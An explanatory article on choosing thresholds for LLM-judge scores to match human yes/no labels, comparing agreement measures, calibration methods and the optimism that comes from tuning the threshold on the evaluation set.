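# Choosing a threshold on LLM scores to match human labels, and how tuning on the evaluation data inflates reported agreement

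## How does a graded LLM score become a yes-or-no label that can be compared with a human's?

Companies now use large language models (LLMs) for a lot of labelling work that people used to do, such as flagging toxic comments, checking search results for relevance and marking student answers. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. Before relying on one, they usually compare its output with the labels that people gave to a sample of the same texts. Often the people answered yes or no, but the model produced a number.

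Suppose a shop has 1,000 customer messages and wants to know which ones ask for a refund. Staff read every message and answer yes or no. These answers are the human labels. An LLM reads the same messages and rates each from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the category "asks for a refund". This number is the graded score. To compare the two, somebody has to pick a threshold t, the score at or above which a message counts as a yes:

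label = yes if score ≥ t, and no if score < t

At a threshold of 70, a message that scores 72 becomes a yes and one that scores 68 becomes a no. At 65, both become yes, so agreement with the staff may change even though the model and messages are the same. Analysts use several rules to choose the threshold, t, and choosing it on the same labels used to measure agreement inflates the measured agreement.

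A threshold uses only the order of the scores. If scores between 0 and 100 were compressed into the range from 80 to 100 without changing their order, some new threshold would produce exactly the same labels. Ties limit the possible splits, because two messages with the same score always get the same label. Scores with k distinct values allow k − 1 ways to split the messages into a yes group and a no group, plus the two trivial options of labeling them all yes or all no. The way the scores are produced therefore matters a good deal, because it affects how many distinct values they take.

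### Four ways to get a score

The simplest way to get a score from an LLM is to ask for a number, but models use very few of the 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had the open-weight model Qwen3-32B classify texts from four data sets and state its confidence in each answer. On 872 movie-review sentences, the model used eight different numbers, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. It used no more than 12 numbers on any of the four data sets. This left wide gaps between usable thresholds. On the movie reviews, one threshold discarded the least confident 23.6% of answers and left 97.9% accuracy among the rest, and the next threshold up discarded 39.7%.

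Newer models behave much the same. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that each used between 15 and 28 distinct confidence scores. The three most common scores made up 78% to 92% of the total. Every model did better with a scale from 0 to 20 than with one from 0 to 100, on a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not help, because the scores stayed bunched near the top.

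Both papers concern a model's confidence in its own answer, which is not quite the same as the refund score. Confidence in a yes-or-no answer is easy to convert to a score (a "no" with 90% confidence is a score of 10 for "yes"), but asking a model to rate how well a text fits a category is a different request. The tendency to give round numbers probably carries over to these ratings, though the exact counts may not.

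A short rating scale, such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, is coarse, and models differ in how much of it they use. Histograms in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) show four models' ratings of candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. The two GPT-OSS models spread their ratings over much of the range, while the two Qwen3 models put most of theirs close to 10, so a threshold of 8 would mean something different for each family. Ratings also vary between runs, and a one-point change flips the label of a text next to the threshold. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), which drew ten ratings for each response, at least one rating in five differed from that response's most frequent rating.

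One way to get a finer score is to use the probabilities behind the rating. Before an LLM writes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token it could write. The method in *TrustJudge* (2025) averages the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability. If the model puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 3, the score is 3.6 instead of 4. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that scores of this kind usually beat the single decoded rating. Merdjanovska and colleagues applied the same averaging to each of the two digits of a stated percentage, then added ten times the expected tens digit to the expected units digit. This gave between 630 and 2,227 distinct values per data set, and reaching 98% accuracy on the movie reviews now meant discarding 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. The ranking barely improved, with the chance that a right answer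 outranks a wrong one rising from 0.661 to 0.670 on average, so most of the gain came from having more possible thresholds.

The third kind of score is the probability the model gives to the word "yes", rather than a number it writes. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, asked seven models whether a student's answer met a grading criterion. Among the 20 most likely tokens at the verdict, they added up the probabilities of all spellings of "yes", and did the same for "no". An analyst can use P(yes) directly or divide it by P(yes) + P(no). The division matters when the model also gives probability to other words. In *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), an instruction-tuned Gemma model (one trained further to follow requests) put 99.5% of its probability on the permitted answer letters under a chat-style prompt, but 74.4% under a plain one.

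Token probabilities rarely tie, but they cluster near 0 and 1. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues pooled them with stated confidences, 86% of the values were above 0.8, and they warn against setting a threshold at an intuitive midpoint. *Releasing the Inner Jev* adds that two instruction-tuned Gemma models were overconfident, with confidence 15 and 23 points above their accuracy, whereas the versions without instruction tuning were not. A score is calibrated if it works as a probability, so that about 70% of the items scored 0.7 are positive. Overconfidence breaks calibration but may not change the order of the items, in which case a different threshold compensates for it. Under a rule such as "yes from 0.9 upwards", however, overconfidence lets through more doubtful items than the user intended. Token probabilities can also be unavailable. Merdjanovska and colleagues could not obtain them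 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Amazon's Bedrock service.

Finally, one can run the same prompt several times with some randomness and use the share of yes answers as the score. Five runs allow six possible shares. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues did this, all five runs agreed on 89.5% of the items, 6.1% split four to one and 4.5% split three to two. Moving the threshold between one vote and five could therefore change the labels of only about a tenth of the items. Five runs also cost five times as much as one.

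### Different judges, different scales

A threshold that works for one LLM judge can work poorly for another, even on the same items. In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) had models decide whether a product was relevant to a shopper's search query and then choose one of six confidence phrases, from "About Even" to "Almost Certain". They converted each phrase to a number between 0.5 and 1, and subtracted that number from 1 when the verdict was "irrelevant". They then applied a threshold of 0.5 to the resulting scores, which had at most 12 distinct values.

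A cut at 0.5 fits Claude 3 Sonnet well. Nearly all the relevant products scored 0.5 or more, most of them between 0.8 and 1, and most of the irrelevant ones scored 0.4 or less. Claude 3 Haiku shows a similar but looser pattern, with some relevant products between 0.6 and 0.8. Jina Turbo, a specialised ranking model that produces its own scores, gave many relevant products 0.4 or less, so a cut at 0.5 labels them irrelevant. Divekar and Majumder describe this as poor calibration, but their histograms mainly show separation, meaning how far apart the scores of relevant and irrelevant products lie. A judge that scored every relevant product 0.40 and every irrelevant one 0.35 would miss every relevant product with a cut at 0.5, but would label every product correctly with a cut at 0.38.

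Li, Zhao and colleagues (January 2026) directly tested the choice of scale in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They allowed fractional scores on every scale so that only the range differed. They then compared the average human score with the average LLM score using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical and drops if they differ in order or general level.

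| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice (moral judgements) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval (summary quality) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (chat answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

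The 0–5 scale agrees best with people overall, but it leads 0–100 by only 0.013, and with 25 items per benchmark the individual rows are rough. The kind of task matters far more than the scale. The best scale also depends on the model. GPT-4o agreed most with people on 0–5 (0.816), and the small Mistral-7B did on 0–100 (0.643). Liu and colleagues also found that the best range varied across judges and data sets, so 0–5 is at most a reasonable default.

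The ICC also penalises a judge that scores everything one point too high, although raising the threshold by one point would cancel that error completely. A scale with a lower ICC could therefore still give better yes-or-no labels. The ICC results do, however, show a risk in moving thresholds between scales. When Li and colleagues compared each model with itself across the three ranges, the average ICC was 0.949 on ToxiGen but 0.740 on MT-Bench. For chat answers, then, a threshold of 3 out of 5 is not equivalent to one of 60 out of 100.

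### Counting agreement

Once a threshold has turned the scores into labels, every item falls into one of four cells. Say that in the refund example the staff found 100 requests among the 1,000 messages, a base rate (the share of human positives) of 10%, and that a threshold of 70 gives these counts:

| | Human: yes | Human: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLM: yes** | 80 true positives (TP) | 90 false positives (FP) | 170 |
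| **LLM: no** | 20 false negatives (FN) | 810 true negatives (TN) | 830 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the common measures of agreement come from these four numbers. The last column below gives the measures for a second batch of 1,000 messages, half of them refund requests (TP = 400, FN = 100, FP = 50, TN = 450). The LLM correctly labels the same share of refund requests, and the same share of other messages, as in the first batch.

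| Measure | Formula | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.47 | 0.89 |
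| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Accuracy doesn't account for how easy the task is. A program that answered no to all 1,000 messages in the first batch would have an accuracy of 0.90, higher than the LLM's, without finding a single refund request. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5 and its Youden's J would be 0. These two measures are always highest at the same threshold, because J is twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1. Neither accounts for how common the positives are, so neither shows that more than half of the LLM's yes labels in the first batch are wrong.

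F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. It ignores true negatives, so adding ten thousand correctly labelled messages that are obviously not about refunds would leave it unchanged. It also depends on which answer the analyst calls positive.

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. In the first batch, the LLM answers yes 17% of the time and the staff 10%. Two raters who answered at random with those frequencies would agree on 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.90 = 0.764 of the messages. The observed agreement is 0.89, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.53. Kappa treats the two raters alike, so swapping the numbers of false positives and false negatives doesn't change it. Like F1, it also depends on the base rate. Both rise from the first batch to the second even though the LLM is no better at telling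 refund requests from other messages.

None of these measures depends on how far a score is from the threshold, so a wrong yes at a score of 71 counts the same as a wrong yes at 99.

### The human labels rest on a cut too

Human labels often start as grades too, and someone has to decide how to turn them into yes or no. For example, if annotators chose among "exact", "high", "partial" and "none", the first two might count as yes. On a public data set with four grades of relevance, Divekar and Majumder kept the "Exact" and "Irrelevant" products and dropped "Substitute" and "Complement" as ambiguous. The clean separation of Claude 3 Sonnet's scores was measured on that data set after these harder middle grades had been removed.

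On search results from their own application, they kept the partial matches. Of the top results for 100 queries, 60.6% were relevant when partial matches counted as irrelevant, and 94.2% were when partial matches counted as relevant. (They shifted the published figures by a random baseline for confidentiality, so the levels mean little.) No single threshold on an LLM's scores can match both sets of labels well, and the stricter labels require a higher one. The wording of the prompt also matters. Their prompt instructed the model to accept partial matches, which conflicts with the strict labels.

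A label can depend on a threshold even when raters answer yes or no directly. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which the same rater finds both answers reasonable. For example, 20% of raters might consider a comment toxic, 50% might consider it harmless, and 30% might think either answer is fair. If the undecided raters split evenly when forced to choose, 35% of all raters answer yes and 65% answer no. The majority vote, which is a threshold at half the raters, makes the gold label "not toxic". Yet half of the raters would have accepted "toxic", and a moderator who wants to catch anything arguably toxic would count this comment as a yes. Nobody can tell this from the forced answers, because they would be the same if 35% of raters firmly believed the comment was toxic and 65% firmly believed it wasn't.

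The loss affects which judge looks best. In a toxicity task with eight LLMs, Guerdan and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first against forced choices, but once raters could mark both answers, it matched human decisions 30% less well than Mistral Small, which had ranked seventh. In the published version of their paper, the largest such gap across 11 rating tasks and nine LLMs is 31%. These figures rest partly on simulation because the existing data sets held only forced human answers. The researchers assumed a range of rates at which people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. At low rates, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as the researchers' own measure.

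Their first recommendation is to give raters a "maybe" option, with instructions on when to use it. They suggest collecting answers both with and without that option for a small subset of items if raters have already answered only yes or no. In their experiments, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete information.

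## Which threshold is best, and for which measure of agreement?

Two analysts with the same scores and the same human labels can reasonably choose different thresholds if they care about different errors. In an invented example, an LLM gave each of 20 items a score of 90, 70, 50, 30 or 10, and people answered yes for 8 of them.

| Score | Human: yes | Human: no | Share of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
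| 70 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.00 |

There are five thresholds to try, apart from labelling everything no.

| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | Kappa | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 70 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
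| 30 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |

Accuracy and kappa are highest at 70 and F1 is highest at 50, while J is the same at both. The two thresholds differ only in how they label the five items that scored 50. Labelling them yes finds two more positives but adds three false positives. Accuracy falls because there is one more error overall. F1 rises because its formula counts each true positive twice and each false positive once. J doesn't change because two is a quarter of the 8 positives and three is a quarter of the 12 negatives.

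The analyst has to choose the measure of agreement before choosing the threshold. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) argues that the choice of measure should follow from what the classification is for.

### Cutting at the midpoint

The simplest rule is to set the threshold at the midpoint of the scale, which is 50 out of 100 or a probability of 0.5. This requires no human labels, so it can't inflate the agreement measured afterwards. If the score is calibrated, the midpoint also maximises accuracy. When an item has probability p of being positive, yes is correct with probability p and no with probability 1 − p, so yes is more likely to be correct when p is above 0.5. In the example, 70 works better than the midpoint because only 40% of the items that scored 50 were positive.

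LLM scores can be much further off than that. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 LLM judge set-ups with 4,501 ratings that US workers gave to AI answers on tasks from their own occupations. On the 1-to-9 scale, a 7 was defined in writing as just good enough to use without edits. With a cut at 7, the workers accepted 61.1% of the answers. Despite this definition, the judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 97.9% (Llama-3.3-70B).

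Differences in how well the judges told good answers from bad don't fully explain this. Opus and one fine-tuned judge ordered pairs of answers the way workers did about equally often (59.5% and 59.6%, counting ties as half), but their average scores were 4.4 points apart. A small average error doesn't prevent the problem either. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.12 points above the workers on average, yet it accepted 78.4% of the answers because many of its scores were close to the threshold.

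### Maximising a measure

The usual alternative is to try every threshold on a set of human-labelled items and keep the one with the best accuracy, F1, kappa or J. Each measure has a break-even probability, above which labelling an item "yes" raises the measure on average. This probability differs between measures, so the best threshold does too.

Labelling one more item yes raises sensitivity by p divided by the number of human positives and lowers specificity by (1 − p) divided by the number of human negatives. These changes cancel in J when p equals the base rate. *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics* (2018) credits this result to Menon and colleagues, who proved it in 2013 for balanced accuracy. In the example, the base rate is 8/20 = 0.40, which is also the share of positives among the items that scored 50, so J is the same whether those items are labelled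 yes or no.

F1 takes a little more algebra. TP + FP is the number of items the LLM labels yes, and TP + FN is the number of human positives, so the formula becomes

F1 = 2TP / (LLM yes labels + human positives)

Labelling one more item yes, when its probability of being a yes is p, adds 2p on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 if 2p is larger than the current F1, or equivalently if p is larger than F1/2. As the threshold moves down from the highest score, F1 therefore keeps rising until the next item's probability is below half the current F1, and there it peaks. The best threshold on a calibrated score is therefore half the best F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this by a slightly different route. In the example, the best F1 is 14/19 = 0.74 and half of it is 0.37, so the items that scored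 50 (0.40) are above the threshold and those that scored 30 (0.25) are below it.

Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold never exceeds 0.5. It also depends on the other items in the data set. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. If that is the highest probability in its batch, the item should be labeled yes. If all the other items in a large batch have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the same item should be labeled no.

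If a score is useless, F1 is highest when every item is labelled yes. With such a score, every item has the same probability of being positive, the base rate b, whatever its score. Labelling k of n items yes then finds kb positives on average, and F1 is about 2kb / (k + nb). This grows with k and reaches 2b / (1 + b) when k = n, which is 0.18 at a base rate of 10%, 0.67 at 50% and 0.95 at 90%. A judge with uninformative scores can therefore get an F1 of 0.95, so readers should compare a tuned F1 with 2b / (1 + b). J and kappa are both 0 when every item is labelled yes.

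Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, give a general condition for the best threshold under measures of this kind. For kappa it works out as a weighted average of the base rate and one half, where κ is the best kappa:

| Measure | Break-even probability | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | (1 − κ) × base rate + κ × 1/2 | 0.46 |
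| J, balanced accuracy | base rate | 0.40 |
| F1 | half the best F1 | 0.37 |

The gaps widen when positives are rare. Holzmann and Klar modelled positives and negatives whose scores follow two bell curves, one standard deviation apart. At a base rate of 10%, the threshold with the best F1 finds 45% of the positives. At 1% it finds 14%, and at 0.1% it finds 3%. Maximising kappa also finds a smaller share of the positives as they become rarer. Maximising J finds 69% of them at any base rate, but it also wrongly labels 31% of the negatives yes. At a base rate of 1%, only about 2% of its yes labels would be right. Holzmann and Klar don't recommend maximising J either, and propose a version of kappa that blends in some J.

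People sometimes balance sensitivity and specificity with another rule, which minimises the straight-line distance to a perfect result (both equal to 1). In the example the distance is 0.38 at a threshold of 70 and 0.36 at 50, so the rule breaks J's tie in favour of 50. It's hard to say why anyone should want to minimise this distance. Perkins and Schisterman compared the two rules for medical tests and showed that only J minimises the overall rate of misclassification for a given weighting of the two errors.

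All these searches use a limited sample of labels, so the threshold that scores best may do so partly by luck. Lipton and colleagues call this a "winner's curse".

### Setting the threshold by costs

Sometimes the analyst can say how bad each error is. If a false positive costs C_FP and a false negative costs C_FN, labelling an item yes costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and labelling it no costs p × C_FN. Yes is the cheaper label when

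p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general form of this threshold that also allows for costs of correct labels. Equal costs give 0.5, the threshold for accuracy. If the shop considers missing a refund request four times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 0.2. In the 20-item example, this means cutting at 30, where the total cost is 7 units (seven false positives), compared with 8 at 50 (four false positives and one miss) and 13 at 70.

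The formula can also be solved for the costs that a measure implies. At a base rate of 10%, maximising J treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false positive. In the example, where the best F1 is 0.74, maximising F1 treats a miss as 1.7 times as bad. If a measure's ratio looks wrong for the task, a different measure is needed.

Costs can differ between items. Elkan's example is credit card fraud, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. Each item then needs its own threshold, and the bank should flag a large payment at a lower probability of fraud than a small one.

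The rule needs calibrated probabilities, and *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds are unreliable when a model is overconfident. An alternative is to add up the costs at every threshold on a labelled validation set and choose the threshold with the lowest total, a method that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) calls thresholding. Elkan gives similar advice for naive Bayes, an older classifier that tends to rank items well but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. LLM token probabilities often have the same fault, so the advice probably applies to them too.

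### Matching the humans' positive rate

Another option is to set the threshold so that the LLM's scores give the same share of yes labels as people do. This requires only the human base rate, not a human label for every item. In the example, people labeled 40% of the items yes. A threshold of 70 gives 30% and a threshold of 50 gives 55%, so 70 is closer, though the scores are too coarse for an exact match. When the rates do match, there are as many false positives as false negatives, so precision, recall and F1 are equal.

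Choosing the threshold so that the predicted rate matches the observed rate suits a project that needs to estimate how common something is. *A comparison of the performance of threshold criteria for binary classification* (Freeman and Moisen, 2008) tested 11 rules on maps predicting where 13 tree species grow in the mountains of northern Utah. A threshold of 0.5 was unreliable for rare species and for poor models, and sometimes made a species look rarer than it was. Matching the observed rate gave the best estimates of how common each species was, with maximising kappa close behind. These two rules also had the highest average kappa on independent test data, though this is less surprising for the rule that maximises kappa.

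Ecologists don't all agree on the best rule. *Modelization of the Current and Future Habitat Suitability of Rhododendron ferrugineum*, about an alpine shrub, cites earlier work that ranked maximising kappa below several other rules, including cutting at the base rate and cutting at the average predicted probability. For a calibrated score, these two rules are the same because the average probability equals the base rate, and they also maximise J. They don't make the share of items the model labels yes match the share humans label yes. In the example, cutting at the base rate of 0.40 labels 55% of the items yes if items tied at the threshold are included.

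*Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) extends rate matching to a whole rating scale. It converts each LLM score to the human score at the same percentile, so the LLM's top fifth of scores maps to the humans' top fifth.

Matching the rate does not show whether the LLM found the right items. In the example, a program that labels 40% of items yes at random also matches the humans' rate.

### Setting a floor or a ceiling

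A team may need to meet a requirement rather than maximise a measure. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes doctors looking for tumours, who want to miss as few as possible and accept more false positives. They could set a minimum recall and use the highest threshold that meets it. In the 20-item example, a minimum of 0.85 gives a threshold of 50. Raising the minimum to 0.95 lowers the threshold to 30 and increases the false positives from four to seven. A moderator who removes posts automatically might instead limit wrong flags to, say, 10% of the negatives and use the lowest threshold that meets that limit, which is 70 in the same example.

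In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) set a minimum match score with experts to decide which radiology reports an LLM could annotate without a human check. They tried confidence thresholds in steps of 0.01 and recorded the lowest one that met the minimum (0.80, 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95), since a lower threshold lets more reports through and saves more work. If none met it, they used the threshold with the best match score. The system could annotate 55% to 90% of the reports automatically, with match scores of 0.86 to 0.92.

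Meeting a floor on a small sample is weak evidence that the threshold will meet it on new items. With only eight human positives, each one missed lowers recall by 12.5 percentage points. Guaranteeing a floor on new items takes further statistical work.

### Calibrating first, then cutting

Several of these rules assume that the score is a probability. If it isn't, the analyst can use human labels to turn it into one, and there are two common methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the labels:

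p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

It has only two numbers to estimate, a and b. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) applies a version of it to the combined verdicts of many LLM judges, using the log-odds of a probability instead of the raw score. In that version, a increases or decreases the judges' confidence, and b corrects an overall bias towards one answer.

Isotonic regression makes fewer assumptions. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error, which also keeps the average prediction equal to the average label. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) fits it to LLM judge scores on a slice of data with trusted labels.

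For the 20 items, isotonic regression returns the share of positives at each score, because those shares already rise with the score. Platt scaling smooths the shares.

| Score | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 70 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

A probability of 1.00 based on three items is too confident, and Platt scaling looks more sensible there. The choice of method also changes the labels, because with the cost threshold of 0.2, isotonic regression gives a cut at 30 and Platt scaling gives one at 50. Only four items scored 30, which is too few to show which cut is right.

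Neither method reverses the order of the items, so calibration adds no new ways to split them, and isotonic regression can remove some by giving neighbouring scores the same value. Calibration mainly helps when the costs or the base rate change, because a user with calibrated scores then knows how to move the threshold, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out. For a single fixed threshold, the score only has to be calibrated at that point.

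The calibration target matters. Lyu and Thompson calibrated their judges to predict the workers' average rating, then applied a threshold of 7 to the predictions. The share of accepted answers was still off by 10.7 percentage points for the median judge, because predicted averages vary less than individual ratings do. Calibrating directly to the probability of a rating of at least 7 reduced the error to 0.1 points or less. But a constant that didn't use the judges' scores did about as well, so an accurate share doesn't show that a judge is good.

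Poor calibration can change which of two models looks better. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) compares a naive Bayes model with a decision tree by averaging the loss over every possible balance between the two error costs. It expresses that balance as a "cost proportion" from 0 to 1.

| Threshold rule | Loss, naive Bayes | Loss, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
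| Score equal to the cost proportion | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Positive rate equal to the cost proportion | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranked items better than the tree. It had a 79% chance of scoring a random positive above a random negative, compared with 67% for the tree. But its scores were less accurate as probabilities, so it did worse than the tree whenever the rule treated them as probabilities, and better under the rule that used only their order.

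### One threshold for all categories, or one for each

The shop may also want to know which messages report a late parcel and which ask to change an address. That gives three yes-or-no questions per message, and the analyst can use one threshold for all of them or a separate one for each. The better choice again depends on the measure. Macro F1 is the average of the categories' F1 scores. Micro F1 is a single F1 score calculated from the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all categories pooled together.

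Fan and Lin, in *A Study on Threshold Selection for Multi-label Classification*, show that an analyst can maximize macro F1 by tuning each category's threshold separately. For micro F1, the best threshold for one category depends on the counts in all the others, so they suggest adjusting the thresholds in turn and repeating the round until micro F1 stops improving.

Micro F1 is the F1 of all the categories' decisions pooled together, so if the scores are calibrated, the argument above gives a single threshold for every category, equal to half the best micro F1. For macro F1, calibrated scores give each category its own threshold, equal to half that category's best F1. With raw LLM scores, a 70 for "asks for a refund" may correspond to a different probability from a 70 for "sounds annoyed". Separate thresholds can then help with either measure, because they partly correct for such differences.

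Tuning for macro F1 can produce clearly wrong labels. Lipton and colleagues assigned subject terms to biomedical articles from a list of 26,853. For "Humans", the best F1 was 0.92, at a threshold of 0.46. For "Platypus", the model's scores were almost uninformative. The best F1 was 0.0005, at a threshold of 0.0002, and the system tagged more than a third of the test articles "Platypus". As in the useless-score result, labelling everything yes gives a tiny F1 and labelling nothing yes gives zero, so the extra labels raise macro F1 slightly, and the false positives don't lower the other categories' scores. Under micro F1, the false positives would lower the score for the whole system, so the best choice is never to use such a term.

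Macro F1 also gives rare categories more influence than common ones, even though it averages them equally. Lipton and colleagues take two categories with base rates of 50% and 10%, and uninformative scores for both. Labelling everything yes gives F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.18, for a macro F1 of 0.42. Labelling the rare category perfectly would raise macro F1 to 0.84, compared with 0.59 for the common category.

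Fan and Lin measured the trade-off on a collection of medical documents with 94 categories, using support vector machines, an older type of classifier. They chose the thresholds by cross-validation on 5,000 training documents and tested them on 5,000 others.

| Thresholds | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Default for every category | 0.118 | 0.454 |
| Tuned for each category | 0.232 | 0.414 |
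| Tuned, with a fallback for weak categories | 0.246 | 0.505 |

Tuning nearly doubled macro F1 but lowered micro F1. If a category's best F1 in validation is below a preset minimum, the fallback raises its threshold to the highest score seen in the validation data, so the system almost never assigns that category. Fan and Lin expected this to lower macro F1 somewhat, but found that it improved both measures.

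Setting a separate threshold for each category requires enough positives in every category. Shetty and colleagues set one for each of four types of finding, using half of 511 test sentences to choose them. The rarest type appeared in 52 of the 511, which leaves roughly 26 positives for choosing its threshold. Each extra threshold fitted to so few labels inflates the reported agreement further.

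## Why does the best threshold on a data set overstate agreement?

Suppose the shop has fixed its LLM and prompt, which together form a frozen scorer, and only has to choose a threshold. It uses 100 messages with human labels to make the choice, and these are its tuning set. It tries every threshold on them, keeps the one with the highest agreement and reports that figure. This is in-sample agreement, because the shop measured it on the same messages it used to choose the threshold. On new messages of the same kind, the threshold will usually agree with the staff less often. The average difference between in-sample agreement and agreement on new messages is called optimism.

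The agreement measured at any single threshold t has two parts:

measured agreement at t = true agreement at t + sampling error at t

The measured agreement at a threshold t is its true agreement, which t would reach on an unlimited number of similar messages, plus a sampling error that depends on which 100 messages are in the tuning set. If somebody fixes t in advance, this error averages zero over many samples (exactly for accuracy and J, nearly for F1 and kappa). But the threshold with the highest measured agreement tends to have a positive error, which won't carry over to new messages.

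### Choosing between two thresholds

Suppose the shop is deciding between thresholds of 65 and 70, and exactly ten of its 100 messages score from 65 to 69. The other 90 get the same label either way. In the long run, 60% of messages in this range ask for a refund, though the shop doesn't know that. With a threshold of 65, the shop labels all ten yes and on average gets six right. With a threshold of 70, it labels them all no and on average gets four right.

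The shop counts the refund requests among its ten messages and keeps whichever threshold matches more of the labels, tossing a coin if there are five of each. The number of requests follows a binomial distribution, which gives these averages:

| | Correct labels among the ten |
|---|---|
| Reported for the chosen threshold | 6.47 |
| Best achievable (always using 65) | 6.00 |
| Delivered by the chosen threshold on ten new messages | 5.47 |

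The reported figure is 0.47 above the best achievable one. This part of the optimism can be called the reporting gap, and it arises because the shop benefits from an unusual sample in either direction. If eight of the ten messages happen to be requests, the shop keeps the threshold at 65 and reports eight correct labels. If only two are, it switches to 70 and again reports eight.

The chosen threshold's accuracy is also, on average, 0.53 percentage points below the best achievable, because the shop picks 70, the worse threshold, in 27% of samples. This real loss of quality can be called the selection loss. Optimism is the sum of the reporting gap and the selection loss. Here it is one percentage point of accuracy, or one message in 100, even with only two thresholds to choose from.

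Neither part can be negative. Let t* be the threshold with the highest true agreement. Since t* is one of the candidates, the highest measured figure in any sample is at least as high as the measured figure at t*. Averaging both over all possible samples gives

average of the highest measured agreement ≥ average measured agreement at t* = highest true agreement

The two sides are equal only if t* has the highest agreement, or ties for it, in every sample. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same result from Jensen's inequality, a general rule about averages of curved functions. The paper calls the result the optimizer's curse and credits the name to Smith and Winkler. The selection loss can't be negative either, because no threshold has higher true agreement than t*.

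### When the score is useless

The reporting gap has an exact formula in the worst case, when the scores are unrelated to the labels. With m positives, m negatives and no tied scores, a threshold that starts above all the scores can be lowered past one item at a time. Each positive it passes raises sensitivity, and therefore J, by 1/m, while each negative lowers specificity, and therefore J, by 1/m. J starts at 0, when every item is labeled no, and ends at 0, when every item is labeled yes. In between, it follows a random walk with m steps up and m steps down, and the best J is the highest point of the walk.

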